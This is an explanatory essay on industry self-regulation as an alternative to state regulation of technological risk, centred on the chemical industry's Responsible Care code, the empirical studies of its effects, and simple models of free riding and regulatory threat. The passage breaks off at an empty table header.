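# Industry self-regulation as an alternative to state regulation of technological risk

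## What industry self-regulation is and how it differs from command regulation

Industry self-regulation is an arrangement in which firms, alone or together, write, check or enforce rules for their own conduct beyond what the law requires. Its usual opposite is command regulation, in which the state sets binding rules, inspects firms and punishes breaches. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which issues workplace safety rules and fines employers who break them, is a command regulator. A chemical makers' association that writes a safety code and expels members who ignore it practises self-regulation. Neither approach is new. *Public and Private Interests in Global Regulation* (Haufler 2001) recounts how merchants in sixteenth-century Europe ran their own rules for trade and disputes. Rulers later wrote much of that merchant law into their own codes.

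Scholars disagree about how much the "self" in "self-regulation" covers. According to Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, lawyers use the term for a collective constraint that does not come directly from government and that produces results individual market behaviour would not. Management researchers often draw the same line. Bowen (2017), in *Marking Their Own Homework*, adopts a definition in which an industry-level organisation, not a single firm, sets and enforces the rules. That definition excludes a company's promises about its own conduct. A broader definition that includes them suits technological risk better, because much of what firms offer the public in that field consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges them to make.

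### Why technological risk is hard for both

According to Ogus, a firm's internal standards need no legal force when suppliers compete, consumers have adequate information, and nobody outside the transaction gets hurt. Hazardous technology does not meet the last condition. In 1984 about twenty tons of methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, killing at least 3,000 people and injuring some 200,000 (Gunningham 1994, in *Policing Pollution*). Most of the dead lived nearby and, not being customers, could not take their business elsewhere. Economists call such harm an externality, and Haufler notes that it is a common justification for state intervention.

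Accidents on that scale are also rare. Gunningham reports 17 potentially catastrophic accidents in the United States between 1964 and 1989 whose releases, by one estimate, exceeded Bhopal's in volume and toxicity. That is fewer than one a year across the national industry, so most plant managers will never see one. An outsider can therefore learn little about a plant's safety from its clean record. A company that cuts maintenance saves money that year, while the accident it has made more likely may never happen.

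The rarity of serious accidents also makes regulation harder for the state. Carrigan and Harrington's *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2015) distinguishes performance regulation, which sets a target and leaves the method to the firm, from means-based regulation, which specifies the technology the firm must use. Performance regulation works when an inspector can measure the result, but nobody wants to wait for an accident to find out whether a firm was safe. Means-based regulation requires technical knowledge held mostly by the firms. Scott's *Reflexive Governance, Regulation and Meta-Regulation* (2010) explains that limited knowledge and capacity are among critics' main objections to command regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) reports that even in nuclear power, US regulators monitored only 1 or 2 percent of safety-related activities at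 plants each year, while the plants' own staff were present for the rest.

### The main arrangements

Several arrangements fall between voluntary commitments by firms and rules written and enforced by government. Ayres and Braithwaite distinguish them by dividing regulation into three tasks that the state can delegate separately: writing rules, monitoring compliance, and punishing violations. For example, the state might let firms write the rules but prosecute violations itself.

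| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-firm pledge | The firm | The firm, which may publish results | Nobody formally; customers, investors and the press can react | Enforces general law only | Monsanto's environmental commitments |
| Trade-association code | The association | Members themselves, sometimes the association | The association, at most by expulsion | Watches, and may threaten a law | Responsible Care (chemicals) |
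| Outside certification | A body separate from the firm | Outside auditors | The certifier, by withdrawing its label | Usually nothing; may recognise the label | Forest Stewardship Council (timber) |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each firm, with agency approval | The firm's own inspectors, whom the agency audits | The firm first, then the state | Approves the rules and holds the firm to them | British offshore oil safety cases |
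| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | An industry-run body | That body | That body, and the agency if need be | Supervises and can change the rules | US brokers' association, today FINRA |
| Command regulation | The state | State inspectors | State agencies and courts | All of it | OSHA workplace rules |

In Ayres and Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation, the government compels each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances. An agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax, and public interest groups may comment on them. The company sets up an independent inspection group at its own expense. Government inspectors mostly check that this group is independent and tough, though they still inspect firms too small to afford one. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, even though the firm wrote them. The compliance director must tell the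 agency whenever managers overrule the group, and failing to do so is a crime.

Outside certification depends on a third-party audit, a check by a body that is neither the firm nor the state, so a certificate is only as reliable as the audit. Bowen's list of recent scandals includes the fatal collapse of Rana Plaza, a Bangladeshi garment factory that an industry scheme had certified.

Industries often combine these arrangements. American nuclear operators answer to a federal regulator and also submit to peer inspection by an institute they set up themselves, which is staffed partly by people from other firms. Carrigan and Harrington conclude that some of the strongest findings in favour of voluntary programmes come from cases where regulators paired them with traditional rules, so a good result for a voluntary scheme often reflects the combined effect of the scheme and the law.

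### The case for self-regulation

Advocates of self-regulation argue first that an industry knows its own business better than the state does. Ogus treats the legislature as a principal choosing the agent that can regulate an activity at the lowest cost, and argues that a body drawn from the trade spends less on learning what standard is workable and on recognising breaches. Ayres and Braithwaite give examples from Braithwaite's fieldwork in drug companies. At one Australian subsidiary of an American firm, three inspectors from headquarters normally came twice a year, unannounced, and spent over a week in the plant. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and employees knew in advance. Company inspectors could also use tricks that the law denied to the state. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff would dismiss any odd result as a testing error,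 so he occasionally slipped understrength product in among the samples to see whether they caught it. These examples come from the more reputable companies, so they show that a willing firm can do a good deal, but not how many firms are willing.

An industry normally pays for its own scheme, while taxpayers pay for a state agency. Ayres and Braithwaite apply the economist Ronald Coase's reasoning about when a company should make a part and when it should buy one, and argue that the state should subcontract regulation where that is cheaper than doing the work itself. Self-regulation can also greatly increase the share of firms inspected. The American securities dealers' association inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the federal Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5 percent of non-member dealers the following year, though these figures don't measure how thorough the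 inspections were. Advocates tend to leave out Ayres and Braithwaite's warning that a legislature short of cash may prefer self-regulation even when it costs more overall, because the expense drops out of the public budget.

Private rules are also quicker and cheaper to amend, which Ogus attributes to their informality. This is an advantage where the technology changes faster than an agency can finish a rulemaking. Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, the agency for competition and consumer protection, argued in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that an industry can apply its accumulated judgment to questions that government finds hard to settle with bright-line rules.

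Finally, people may take correction better from people like themselves. Ayres and Braithwaite cite interviews with construction workers who resented the company's safety engineer but accepted much blunter criticism from a fellow worker. The effect has limits, though. When Braithwaite asked a production manager in Guatemala whether he saw the auditors from headquarters as part of his team, the manager said he thought of them "as a pain in the ass."

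### The case against it

Ayres and Braithwaite themselves raise the plainest objection, which is that companies may be better able than the government to police their own business but unwilling to do so. A voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the company money and those that cost it nothing to fix. It will even stop some profitable ones, to maintain employees' long-run commitment to the rules. Managers will commonly ignore recommendations that go further. This is a serious gap for rare accidents, because the firm may never see the benefit of expensive precautions.

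Gunningham summarises critics' complaints about self-regulation as weak standards, ineffective enforcement, and punishment that is "secret and mild". He also quotes Braithwaite's suspicion that it is sometimes "a strategy to give the government an excuse for not doing its job". Carrigan and Harrington lend this suspicion some support, noting that self-regulation often serves to dissuade an agency from imposing stricter requirements.

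Economists add the problem of capture, in which firms control the rule-maker that should restrain them. Firms have to spend money and effort to win over an independent agency, in competition with rival interests, but they avoid this when the state delegates rule-making to them. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay as saying that "regulatory capture is there from the outset". Governments have little reason to undo the arrangement, because they can take credit for protecting the public while the costs never appear in public accounts.

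Legal critics question the legitimacy of self-regulation, and their objection would stand even if the rules were good, because a trade body exercises power without answering to the public through constitutional channels. Ogus reports that they find this hardest to accept where the rules affect third parties, and that they see a breach of the separation of powers where one body writes the rules, interprets them, judges the accused and imposes the penalty. The first complaint applies directly to technological risk, because people living beside a plant are third parties with no vote in the association.

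Self-regulation can also hurt rivals. A body that controls who may practise a trade can keep newcomers out and let its members charge more. Studies reviewed by Ogus that controlled for education and responsibility found strong evidence of excess earnings among lawyers, dentists, dry cleaners and eyeglass suppliers, but the results for architects and several medical professions were less conclusive. Pitofsky wanted forceful antitrust enforcement wherever competitors used self-regulation to disadvantage new rivals or new forms of competition. However, the studies concern prices in licensed occupations rather than accident risk, and a voluntary code that cannot stop anyone from trading has much less power to exclude. As a remedy, Ogus discusses making several self-regulatory bodies compete, so that customers can choose the mix of price and standards they prefer. This might restrain professions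 such as dentistry, but it does little for a chemical plant's neighbours, who choose neither the plant nor its rules.

Supporters of self-regulation and of command regulation agree that firms know the most about their own operations. They disagree about how firms will use that knowledge, and no general argument settles the question because industries differ.

### Gunningham and Rees's institutional account

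In *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997), Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees tried to explain the difference by looking at industries as groups. They argue that self-regulation can be an effective and efficient means of social control, at least in some contexts. They contend that economists have largely ignored it because economics focuses on individual rather than group behaviour, and that mainstream theorists of regulation dismissed it too early. Their approach is institutional in Scott's sense, in which institutions include informal social norms as well as formal rules. These norms and rules limit what people in a regulated field can do and even what they can imagine doing.

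Gunningham and Rees examine self-regulation from five vantage points. The first is mediating institutions, which stand between the individual and the state. In industry, these are typically trade associations. An association can bring competitors together and let them hear what the others think of them. Scott explains that such communities influence their members because people want approval and belonging and fear ostracism.

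Industrial morality is an industry's shared sense of how a decent operator behaves. Rees uses the phrase as a chapter title in *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on how American nuclear operators changed their safety practices after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Canadian chemical industry's code uses similar language, including "an ethic, an attitude, a method of thinking", which is quoted in *Voluntary Codes*, a Canadian study of such schemes. Sceptics may object that moral language is easy to adopt. Bowen reports that critical management scholars see it as a way for companies to control how the public discusses a problem, though some of them accept that even "aspirational talk" can start a learning process.

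Institutionalised responsibility means turning a company's public commitments into posts, budgets and reporting lines. Haufler describes management and accounting systems that assign these commitments to specific roles. A practical test is whether anyone in the firm has the authority to stop a dangerous operation, and what happens when a more senior manager disagrees.

Industries seldom regulate themselves without outside pressure. Haufler observes that in many cases an oil spill or the exposure of sweatshop conditions mobilises campaigners, and new industry principles follow. Pressure also affects enforcement. The studies of advertising that Ogus reviews found that self-regulatory bodies took an aggressive stance only where they perceived a threat of public intervention.

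The last perspective includes the state and third parties, such as community groups, unions and auditors. Gunningham had already concluded, from the chemical industry, that self-regulation would work better in a three-sided arrangement where government shares the regulating and third parties oversee it.

All this differs from an account that sees only the single firm's profit. In the version that Ayres and Braithwaite take from the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser, a firm complies with a rule when

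cost of compliance < probability of detection × penalty if detected.

If the penalty is $1 million and the chance of detection is 5 percent, the expected penalty is $50,000, and a firm that weighs only the cost of compliance against that figure will not buy an $80,000 safeguard. Tightening the rule raises the cost of compliance but leaves the expected penalty roughly the same, so some firms stop complying, and past a certain point a stricter standard makes the industry's overall performance worse. By this reasoning, a firm does more than the law requires only when doing so saves money, impresses buyers or avoids a greater cost.

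The institutional account is consistent with that arithmetic but adds effects that one firm's calculation leaves out. One is shared reputation, the public standing that all firms in an industry gain or lose together. Lenox (2004) reports in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that American chemical makers hoped acting voluntarily would improve their whole industry's reputation. In this account, belonging to a group can also change what managers consider acceptable.

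The two accounts predict different behaviour when pressure eases. If firms care only about profit, they should cut back their efforts as soon as detection or penalties fall. If norms and internal posts have become established, some of the improvement should last. The accounts are hard to tell apart because most schemes begin just after a scandal, when both predict better behaviour. Bowen finds mounting evidence that industry-led schemes often fail to fix the problems they target. It is safer to use the five vantage points as a list of what to look for in a scheme than as a reason to expect success.

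Anyone designing or judging a self-regulatory scheme has to work out whether the industry has its own reason to police itself and what a threat of law would add. They also have to determine who writes the rules, whom the rules bind, who checks compliance, who punishes violations and which powers the state keeps. The same questions apply to the safety promises of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and to the accord, standards body and laws that have developed around those promises.

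## Deciding whether an industry has reason to police itself

Self-regulation costs money, so an assessment of any industry should start with what its firms stand to lose if they do nothing. Some losses, such as a wrecked plant, a lawsuit or months without production, fall on the careless firm alone, and no firm needs an association to make it care about those. An industry scheme is useful only when one firm's failure also causes losses for its competitors, who had no say in how it ran its plant.

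The most familiar reason for an industry to police itself is that its companies share a reputation. People who cannot tell a careful company from a careless one judge both by the worst they have heard about the industry. The American chemical industry's own polls, cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that when Dow Canada measured opinion by distance from its plants in the early 1980s, people within six kilometres held specific opinions about Dow.

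Other outsiders can spread the cost of one firm's conduct. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes how the US government could not establish who had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the cleanup. Investors also spread the cost. In one study the paper cites, a drug recall by one company lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1 percent, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company doing the recalling.

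Barnett and King measured the effect for chemicals by following the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone. They compared each price with what the overall market's movement would have predicted. Before the 1984 Bhopal disaster, an average accident cost other firms in the same industry about 0.3 percent of their share value. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, it cost them about 1.1 percent. Bhopal itself was left out as too extreme, so the rise comes from how investors reacted to ordinary accidents afterwards. These are small movements in noisy data (the models explain 1 or 2 percent of the variation in share prices), but they are among the most direct measurements of shared reputation.

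### Free riders and adverse selection

A shared reputation gives firms a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to leave the cooperating to others. If most firms spend heavily on safety and public opinion of the industry improves, every firm benefits, including free riders that avoided paying for safety. Some free riders never join the scheme. Others sign the code but skip the expensive parts, which they can do whenever nobody checks. Economists call this second problem moral hazard, because the cover of membership reduces a firm's reason to be careful.

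Adverse selection occurs when a scheme mainly attracts poor performers. These firms gain the most from membership because they are the most likely to face a lawsuit, a campaign or an inspector, and membership lets them argue that they followed accepted practice. Unless the scheme has some way of keeping them out, it can fill up with them. King and Lenox describe the result as a "smoke screen". Firms acting on their own would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences, but firms that have all signed the same code look alike.

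Barnett and King list the conditions a badge must meet to separate good firms from bad. Joining must burden poor performers more than it benefits them, while still appealing to good performers. Someone credible must check compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms. The first condition is especially awkward for trade associations, because they depend on members' support and most of what they do, such as lobbying, works better with more members.

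### An illustrative case: ten firms and one accident

Suppose a hypothetical industry has ten firms. Each can spend c = 10 on a precaution that lowers the chance of an industry-wide accident by r = 0.01, or one percentage point. An accident would cost each firm L = 300, whichever plant it happened at, and would cost outsiders H = 10,000.

A firm deciding alone compares its cost of 10 with its own gain, rL = 0.01 × 300 = 3, and does not act. But its precaution also protects the other nine firms, so the industry gains 10rL = 30. If all ten firms take the precaution, the chance of an accident falls by ten percentage points. Each firm then saves 30 in expected losses and pays 10, for a net gain of 20.

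If one firm quietly stops cooperating, it saves 10 and its expected loss rises by only 3, so it is 27 ahead instead of 20. Quitting gains a firm 7 however many of the others cooperate. Each firm therefore has a reason to break the agreement, even though all ten would be better off keeping it.

The agreement need not collapse completely. Four firms acting together each save 12 and pay 10, for a gain of 2 apiece, while the other six pay nothing and gain 12. If each of the four believes the rest would give up when it left, it will stay to keep its gain of 2. Lenox cites theoretical work in which fear that the scheme will fail keeps a critical number of firms inside it. A single large firm can also keep a scheme going. If one of the ten stood to lose 1,200 instead of 300, its own precaution would save it 12 and cost 10, so it would pay for the precaution whatever the others did. King and Lenox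 think DuPont was in roughly that position in American chemicals.

But if the firms rely on four volunteers, they miss six precautions, each worth 30 to the industry. To get them, the firms need some form of enforcement that penalizes any quitter by more than the 7 it gains by quitting.

Enforcement doesn't help when a precaution costs more than the industry gains from it. Suppose the precaution costs 50 instead of 10. The industry still gains only 30, so ten firms would decline it even if they trusted each other completely and had perfect inspection and severe penalties. Yet the gain to society, counting the outsiders, is r(10L + H) = 0.01 × (3,000 + 10,000) = 130.

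| Who decides | Gain from one firm's precaution | Worth buying at c = 10? | Worth buying at c = 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | rL = 3 | No | No |
| Ten firms together | 10rL = 30 | Yes | No |
| Society, including outsiders | r(10L + H) = 130 | Yes | Yes |

Society should want any precaution that costs between 30 and 130, but even an honest industry association has no reason of its own to require one. L would have to rise from 300 to 500 for the industry to break even on a precaution that costs 50, and the threat of a law is one thing that can raise L.

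An industry can also lower L. If advertising persuaded the public not to blame every firm for one firm's accident, and each firm's loss fell below 100, the industry's gain from a precaution would drop below 10, and even the cheap precaution would no longer be worth buying. King and Lenox make this point by comparing a trade association with a fishermen's union. Fishermen who talk about conservation while overfishing will still run out of fish, whereas an association protecting a reputation can change public perception without reducing the hazard.

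### Conditions that help, and signs that they are missing

| Condition | How it helps | Signs that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Each can watch the others, and one departure matters | Hundreds of producers, most of them outside the association |
| Similar firms | One rule costs everyone about the same | Members seek exemptions, or the code lists activities because nobody could agree on results |
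| Visible conduct | Members and outsiders can tell who is shirking | The only evidence is what each firm reports about itself |
| No easy entry | Newcomers cannot undercut the firms that pay for precautions | New producers or imports keep arriving, with no name to protect |
| A disaster blamed on all | Each firm has reason to care how its rivals behave | After an accident, customers move to rivals and the rivals' shares rise |

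Differences in cost between firms make agreement harder. In the example, if the precaution costs one firm 10 and another 40, a uniform rule makes the second firm spend more than the industry gets back, and that firm will press the association for a weaker rule. Differences in size, however, can help, because the largest firm may be willing to start the scheme and pay more than its share. The most promising industry would have firms with similar plants and one or two members with far more to lose than the rest.

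Many of the successes of self-regulation come from fisheries and similar industries because violations there are easy to see. Lenox recounts that in some New England lobster communities, people who find a neighbour overfishing cut the buoys off his traps. Overfishing harms the other fishermen themselves. Competitors have a much harder time observing a chemical company's maintenance budget, and the people the company endangers may be outside the industry.

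American chemical makers met some of these conditions in the late 1980s. The public had blamed the whole industry for the Bhopal disaster. Since 1987 federal law had made each plant's toxic emissions public, but not the state of its safety systems. But the industry had around 1,500 firms, in businesses as different as industrial gases and synthetic fibres. A cautious forecaster would have expected the big, well-known companies to start a scheme and many others to free-ride, whether or not they joined.

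### Responsible Care: origin and contents

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted its Responsible Care code in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 percent. Executives openly acknowledged the connection with Bhopal. Barnett and King quote a Dow vice president who said that however well his company performed, "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt."

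The association required its 180 or so members, which produced most of the industry's output by volume, to adopt the code. The code consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes of practice, covering community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks), employee health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship. Together these contained more than 100 management practices.

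Nearly all of them specified what a firm should do rather than what it should achieve. The pollution prevention code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and each firm chose its own targets. King and Lenox remark that a company could have satisfied it by using less paper in its offices.

The association did little to enforce the code, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider verified. The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. It did offer help to members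 whose progress seemed slow.

Peer pressure was supposed to make up for this. Chief executives met regularly, and those from leading companies could press the laggards in person. The association also spent millions on advertising, and members conducted thousands of plant tours. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, recount how the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American campaign network, tested the openness that the code promised. In 1992 it telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about their policies. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered all nine. When PIRG repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide information that the code obliged them to share.

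### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox could test the code because the emissions law requires manufacturers above a certain size to report their releases of listed chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the Environmental Protection Agency. They used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms. There were 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. The rest of the industry served as the comparison group.

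The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a simple total of pounds emitted would have counted food colouring the same as phosgene. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. The study then predicted each plant's emissions from its size, its specific branch of the industry and the year, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with bigger plants counting for more.

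Large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals, and firms with well-known names were more likely to belong. (To measure fame, King and Lenox asked business students which companies and brands they recognised.) The theory of shared reputation predicts this, since these firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than non-members of the same size in the same branch, and tended to operate in more polluting branches, as adverse selection would produce. This pattern did not worsen over time. Firms that joined after 1990 resembled the founders, and clean firms did not leave in noticeable numbers.

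Members' emissions scores improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation of a firm's annual change was about 0.4. The gap was small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for every fixed characteristic of each firm, a method that estimates the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. They concluded, reasonably, that the code had probably not helped, but were more hesitant to say it had done harm.

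The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but this is not good evidence that the code worked. The annual rate of reduction among non-members rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while the rate among members rose by less than 2. In the code's favor, King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn attention to the firms outside it and put pressure on them. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

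### Separating the code's effect from the firms that chose it

Comparisons of this kind are difficult because firms decided for themselves whether to join. If dirty firms join because they expect trouble cutting their emissions, the code will look useless even if it helps them a little. It will look effective even if it does nothing when firms join because they were about to clean up anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the King and Lenox results inconclusive partly for this reason. They also objected that the earlier study had estimated plant sizes partly from plants' reported changes in output, which plants recorded in different ways, so that one whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

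They looked for instrumental variables, which are factors that pushed a firm towards joining but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. If Dow faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, it may decide to join, which puts its Louisiana plant under the code as well. The pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on emissions in Louisiana, so any change there after Dow joins is more likely to come from the code. For companies with several plants, they therefore used the characteristics of the other plants. For all companies, they also used how common membership was in the firm's branch of the industry and whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed, when it would have joined for the lobbying and the publicity.

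The final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent, and its pollution per employee by 15.1 percent, compared with equivalent plants outside the code. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so a member plant was about four years behind.

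The method depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check. If an engineer in New Jersey sends a design for cutting emissions to a plant in Louisiana, the two plants are not independent and the estimate will be inaccurate. The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. In the earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, the average effect was close to zero and not significant. No version of the study found evidence that the code reduced members' pollution, and neither did King and Lenox, who used a quite different approach. The code might have increased pollution because regulators relaxed their scrutiny of members, or because firms treated joining as a substitute for doing the work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention both possibilities but did not test either.

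### The same code and a different outcome

Responsible Care was a response to an accident and covered more than emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study, examines workplace accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years. It counts those that employers had to report to the federal safety agency, meaning at least one death or three people in hospital. The study again needed something that influenced joining but had no other effect on accidents, and used the share of a firm's emissions that fell under strict new air-pollution rules. A firm with a large share had to clean up anyway, so the code's promise on pollution cost it little extra, and joining brought good publicity. The equipment involved, which burns or absorbs fumes before they are released, should not affect whether a worker falls or a vessel bursts.

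By this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. For the accidents most closely related to the code, including fires, explosions and leaks, it prevented 5.75 per 100, or 86 percent.

These remarkable figures probably overstate the code's effect. The sample contained only 304 accidents, and the effect is significant only at the looser 10 percent level. The raw accident rate was also higher for members, at 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year against 1.12 for non-members, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*. The 69 percent reduction depends on the model's estimate that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the code, nearly four times the rate outside it. Member plants may well be more dangerous, but that is a large difference to infer. When Finger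 and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched each member plant with non-members that had similar observable characteristics, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30 percent. That estimate looks safer, though it misses any differences between the plants that the data do not record.

So the best available evidence suggests that one code made its members' plants somewhat safer to work in, but no cleaner, over the same fourteen years. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by what each improvement was worth to the firm. An accident destroys the firm's own property, with losses averaging $26 million in the studies they cite, and raises its insurance and liability costs. Preventing accidents depends heavily on senior managers paying attention, which can be encouraged by requiring the chief executive to sign a report, and workers have good reason to help.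 Cutting emissions requires buying new equipment, and because several of the chemicals were unregulated, a company that cut them might gain nothing in return.

In the terms of the ten-firm example, accident prevention has a large L and pollution is nearly all H. The code seems to have worked where firms already had a good private reason to improve and needed reminding of it, so either measure alone would give an incomplete picture of its effect. Neither study measured the risk that led to the code, a release that kills people living nearby. Such releases are too rare to count, and the accident figures cover harm at work.

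### What changed after the criticism, and whether it helped

The association responded in 1996 with a system in which people from other chemical companies reviewed each member's management of the code. These reviews were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. In June 2002 the association approved outside certification. Members had to start obtaining certificates from independent auditors in 2005, finish the first round by the end of 2007, and renew every three years. It is less clear how much the penalties changed. Barnett and King report that the association, under new leadership, disciplined some members for lax behaviour, but Li and colleagues wrote in 2014 that it had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

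Its defenders have a respectable case, based partly on the accident study and partly on share prices. Barnett and King found that after 1989 the damage an average accident did to other chemical companies became negligible, and that the improvement came from accidents at members' plants. Adding the days elapsed since Bhopal to the model explained nothing further, so time alone did not account for the change. They suggest that members' openness with neighbours and officials, and their quick help in an emergency, stopped one company's accident from harming the others. Members got no more protection than non-members, so the firms that paid for the code were benefiting the whole industry. But lowering L in this way also lowers the reward for safety, and share prices cannot show whether the public was right to be reassured.

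The American Chemistry Council's own *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 24 percent reduction in Tier 1 process safety events, the most serious class in the industry's reporting standard, and a third consecutive year of record low employee safety incident rates. These figures cover only members, so they cannot show whether the code made plants safer or chemical plants were improving generally. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* puts members at three times safer than chemical companies outside the association, but does not consider whether safer firms are more likely to join. It also quotes the association's chief executive, Chris Jahn, complaining that an incident at any company, member or not, "gives us a black eye", so chemical companies evidently still share the reputation that led to the code.

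Critics' figures have the same weakness. PIRG's *Irresponsible Care* counted at least 25,188 accidents since 1990 at plants owned by the association's members, or about five a day, with no decline. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found 304 accidents in fourteen years among members and non-members combined, so PIRG must have been counting much smaller events. It also did not compare members with non-members.

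Whether members look safer than non-members can depend on whether accidents are counted per plant or per worker. Members had more accidents per plant in the raw data, but their plants were also much bigger, averaging 264 employees against 102 in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft. Dividing accidents per plant by employees per plant gives members roughly half as many accidents per worker. The two samples are not identical, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows how both sides can cite accurate figures.

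Two studies have measured the effect of the reformed code by comparing changes at member plants after certification began with changes at non-member plants over the same years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions from 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period and also found no discernible effect on average.

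The accident finding is weak evidence against certification. Li and colleagues' 2014 draft covered only 150 accidents in sixteen years, with none at members' plants in 2004 or 2009, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They also thought there might have been little left to gain. When they applied a method like Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to the years 1995 to 2010, membership no longer made a significant difference to accidents. Perhaps the early members had already made the easy improvements, or the rest of the industry had caught up.

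The emissions result is more damaging, because there was plenty of room for improvement and critics had asked for certification as the remedy. It is less surprising given that auditors certified that a firm had the management system the code described. A firm can use an excellent system to pursue modest targets that it has set for itself.

Both studies stop at 2010, so they do not cover the new codes on process safety and product safety that the association approved in 2012. The effect of those codes has yet to be studied, and this will not be easy because membership records are hard to obtain. Li and colleagues repeatedly telephoned and emailed the association for records showing which plants belonged to members in the years before certification. It refused, so they had to fill in three years by assumption.

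## Estimating what a threat of law will produce

A threat of law gives competitors a common interest in good conduct, much as a shared reputation does, because binding rules would raise costs for all of them. In the ten-firm example, each firm stood to lose 300 from an accident, but the industry would break even on a precaution costing 50 only if each stood to lose 500. A government can raise each firm's potential loss by the remaining 200 without passing a law, if firms believe it would respond to an accident with rules that cost each of them that much.

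Firms may also act early because a voluntary step is cheaper than the law it prevents. They can choose their own methods, where a statute might prescribe a particular machine, and they avoid years of lobbying and litigation. They may also be able to do less than the law would have required. Savings on equipment and lawyers cost the public nothing, but when firms save money by leaving more of the hazard in place, their neighbours bear the risk. So an estimate has to cover how much firms will promise and how much of the promise they will keep.

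Some firms would welcome a law. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) cites theoretical work in which a company cleans up early to prompt stricter standards that hurt its rivals more than itself. Most models of regulatory threat omit this motive and assume that firms would prefer no law.

### What an industry will accept

Regulatory threat is the chance, as firms see it, that the state will impose binding rules if they do not act. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) includes this chance in a model of negotiation between a regulator and either a polluting firm or an industry representative. In the model, the legislature may pass a law if the talks fail.

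Let v be the reduction in pollution that the industry promises and m the reduction that the law would require. C(v) and C(m) are what each would cost the industry, and t is the chance of the law. An industry that refuses to deal expects to pay t × C(m), so it will accept any promise for which

C(v) ≤ t × C(m).

Suppose a reduction of size a costs 0.005a², and the law would require a reduction of 100. Each further unit costs more than the one before, as is usual in cleanup, because firms take the cheapest measures first. Obeying the law would cost 0.005 × 100² = 50. If the industry puts the chance of a law at 0.4, it expects to pay 0.4 × 50 = 20 by waiting, and the same 20 would pay for a voluntary reduction of about 63. Without a deal, the public has a 0.4 chance of a reduction of 100 and otherwise gets nothing, which averages 40.

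| Chance of a law (t) | Industry's expected cost of waiting | Largest reduction it will accept | Average reduction without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
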